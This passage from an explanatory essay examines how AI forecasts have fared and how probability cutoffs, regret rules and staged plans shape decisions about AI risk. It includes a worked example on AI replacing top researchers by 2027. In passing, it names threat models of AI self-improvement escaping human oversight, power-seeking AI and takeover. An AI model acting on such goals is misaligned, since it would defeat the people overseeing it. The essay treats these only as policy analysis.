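The average is 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters and 24.6 per cent for the experts. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score in mid-2022, and the central estimate was 12.7 per cent, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

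In another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), most participants thought AI would not match a team of expert virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers checked and found that a model had already done so.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts every month. In its first results, published in late 2025, the panel gave about a 23 per cent chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The proof also makes the two slowest British scenarios look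 dated, because in both, AI still has limited ability to produce novel insights in 2030.

Other forecasts greatly overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a human can within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk promised a million self-driving taxis by the end of 2020.

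Forecasters have also expected AI tools to help more than they did. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38 per cent, but the programmers took 19 per cent longer with it.

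Forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on well-defined tests and to expect AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. When its members graded it in early 2026, they found that the measurable trends had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A planner should therefore check which kind of event a forecast concerns before applying a cutoff to it.

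### What a 5 per cent cutoff would have removed

With a 5 per cent cutoff, a planner who relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have excluded the Olympiad result and kept the other three, while one who relied on the experts would have kept all four. With a 10 per cent cutoff, the first planner would have excluded three of the four and the second only the Olympiad result.

The Olympiad result is a reason to trust the experts more on this kind of question. It doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen. Under Halpern and Leung's updating rule, if the two groups' forecasts started with equal weights, this result alone would cut the superforecasters' weight to about 0.27 of the experts'.

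The cutoff matters most for the disasters that the tournament was about.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Effect of a 5 per cent cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% | Removed on the superforecasters' figure only |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | Removed on both |

Nobody can check these figures yet. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the long-term risks, so the Olympiad gives little guidance on whose extinction estimate to use.

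Whether a scenario passes the cutoff also depends on the period considered. In the biology study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI matched the virologists. Both figures fall below a 5 per cent cutoff. But a yearly chance of 1.5 per cent amounts to about 14 per cent over ten years, so a planner who considered a decade at once would keep the epidemic in the analysis.

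A cutoff can also remove futures in which little changes. A health minister who shared Hinton's confidence in 2016 might have thought there was less than a 5 per cent chance that hospitals would still need many radiologists five years later. A 5 per cent cutoff would have removed that future from her analysis, and she would have found no regret from closing the training programmes.

### AI that can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027

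Suppose a government must decide, at the start of 2027, whether to act early or wait for clearer evidence. Acting early means paying now for secure data centres, inspectors and emergency powers over AI development. The government fears that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive by the end of 2027. Such AI could speed up its own development too quickly for anyone to respond.

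The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast for AI replacing the best researchers had given only even odds of it happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

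Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself a month earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

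Both reports could be right, since they concern different laboratories and one is a forecast. The index was steady up to October, but that doesn't show it will stay steady in 2027. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark weakens the October report as evidence against acceleration, but he gave no measurement to compare with the index.

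In this example, the government faces the same costs as in the sea wall case. Acting early corresponds to building the high wall and costs 70 whether or not the AI arrives. Waiting corresponds to building the low wall and costs 30 if the AI doesn't arrive and 150 if it does. The figures are invented, but reusing them keeps the break-even probability at one third.

*Expert screening.* In the British scenarios, no AI surpasses experts across the board before 2029. If the government takes its list from them, the list omits the feared event and minimax regret recommends waiting. If the government keeps every future it can't discount on the evidence, the list includes the event. The largest regret is then 80 for waiting and 40 for acting early, so the rule recommends acting early. OpenAI's mechanism test would also keep the event, because the company already tracks AI self-improvement and describes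 how self-improvement could escape human oversight.

A 5 per cent cutoff would give the same result as the possibility test for anyone who finds the AI Futures Project even slightly credible. A government that trusted the project completely would put the chance above one half, so one that gave it a one-in-ten chance of being right would still get about 5 per cent from that source alone.

Suppose the government uses a probability interval. A sceptic reads Google DeepMind's steady index as a sign that 2027 will resemble 2026 and puts the chance of the event at 5 per cent. The AI Futures Project says "likely", and the government has to turn that word into a number for the top of its range.

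| Range for the event | Worst-case expected cost | Scenario-by-scenario regret | Distribution-by-distribution regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–30% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 5–60% | Act early | Act early | Wait |
| 5–65% | Act early | Act early | Act early |

Reading "likely" as 65 per cent instead of 60 changes the last column, because it raises the midpoint of the range from 32.5 to 35 per cent, which is above one third. The first row shows the result if the government excludes the AI Futures Project's forecast as too extreme. An official can get that result just by deciding whose opinion counts, without anyone having to call the event implausible.

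The government could instead use an entropy neighbourhood around a single model of AI progress. If that model extends the steady trend and gives the event a 5 per cent chance, the thresholds are the same as in the town's flood model. Worst-case expected cost recommends acting early above a radius of 0.40, and distribution-by-distribution regret does so above 1.38. A radius of about 1.15 is just large enough to include a 60 per cent chance, and at that radius only worst-case expected cost recommends acting early. If the reference probability is 60 per cent, both rules recommend acting early at every radius.

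The choice of reference model therefore matters more than the radius, and the forecasters disagree about which model to use. A model that gave the event no chance in 2027 would exclude it at any radius. Detection-error probabilities don't help much in setting the radius either, because there are no past cases of AI replacing its own researchers, and without records the test excludes nothing. Several more months of capability index data could help distinguish steady from accelerating progress, but the government would have to wait for the data.

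The choice becomes easier if the government can prepare in stages. Suppose it drafts the powers and hires the inspectors now, but brings the expensive measures into force only when AI passes an agreed test. Suppose also that this plan costs the same as the better medium wall, 45 if the AI doesn't arrive and 100 if it does. With a probability range of 5 to 60 per cent, its largest distribution-by-distribution regret is about 12, compared with 32 for waiting and 34 for acting early. The staged plan also has the smallest maximum regret if the range ends at 65 per cent, and with either range if regret is calculated scenario by scenario. Acting early still has the lowest worst-case expected cost.

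The agreed test would need to be chosen carefully. One of OpenAI's definitions of critical self-improvement is that, for several months, models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time a government had confirmed it, the staged plan might turn out nearly as badly as waiting.

The costs could also matter more than the probability. If being caught unprepared cost 1,030 instead of 150, acting early would be cheaper on average than waiting whenever the chance of the event was above 4 per cent. Even the sceptic, who puts the chance at 5 per cent, should then prefer to act early, but a 6 per cent cutoff would remove the event from his list.

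### Whether AI policy should use probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. An insurer can count past car accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they regard the resulting numbers as feelings presented with false precision.

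They add that a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with rare events, because the usual scoring rule penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who says 1 per cent when the true chance is one in 10,000 raises her expected penalty by only about 0.0001, while saying 40 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent raises it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. She can therefore overstate rare dangers a hundredfold and still rank near the top.

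The tournament supports them on extinction, where the two groups still disagreed widely after months of argument and nobody can say which is closer to the truth. Their argument is weaker for the arrival of powerful AI by a given date. Forecasters can be scored on such questions within a few years, and where they were wrong on the 2022 benchmark questions, they guessed too low.

An official who argues that probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy can't also dismiss AI takeover as too unlikely to consider, because that cutoff depends on the same estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason for restraint. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns what a government must be able to justify, so it doesn't require anyone to judge the danger improbable.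 They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as the staged plan.

Those who prefer explicit probabilities reply that officials will use likelihoods anyway, and that written numbers can be examined. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps, starting with whether people can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Each figure is conditional on the steps before it:

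0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The third factor is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. If a critic lowers it from 40 to 35 per cent, his original estimate falls from 5.1 to 4.5 per cent, and a 5 per cent cutoff removes the whole scenario. This is a poor way to decide whether to consider a catastrophe, but the critic can see exactly where she and Carlsmith disagree.

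Explicit numbers also let other people discover mistakes. We know how badly the superforecasters misjudged the Olympiad because they wrote down a probability of 2.3 per cent. If AI surpasses experts in 2027, the British scenarios will have missed it, but nobody will be able to tell how confident their makers were that it wouldn't happen.

Advocates of exploratory modelling would use probabilities only at the end of the analysis, as in Robust Decision Making. Max Reddel's essay *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* (2023) recommends such methods for AI governance. Leaving likelihood until last suits the 2027 decision, because the government then has to judge only whether the chance is above one third and needn't choose between 5 and 60 per cent. The difficulty is that these methods need a computer model, and a model of self-improving AI would rest largely on guesses, much like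 the 10 per cent acceleration in the OECD's extrapolation. Hydrologists, by contrast, can test a river model against decades of measurements.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position between these camps. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2023), he argues that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities to outcomes, including for some problems raised by AI. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this condition from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case, a tempting response to such uncertainty, can go wrong if it is very costly, creates uncertain risks of its own, or gives up large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles".

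Minimax regret counts large benefits that a policy would forgo, which a rule that looks only at the worst outcome may ignore. Suppose early action would also delay a cure for a common disease, adding a loss of 60 if the feared AI doesn't arrive. The total loss in that future is then 130 for acting early and 30 for waiting, so acting early has a regret of 100. This exceeds waiting's maximum regret of 80, so minimax regret recommends waiting. A company that opposes regulation could get this result by promising a large enough benefit, so the government has to screen promised benefits for plausibility as strictly as it screens dangers.
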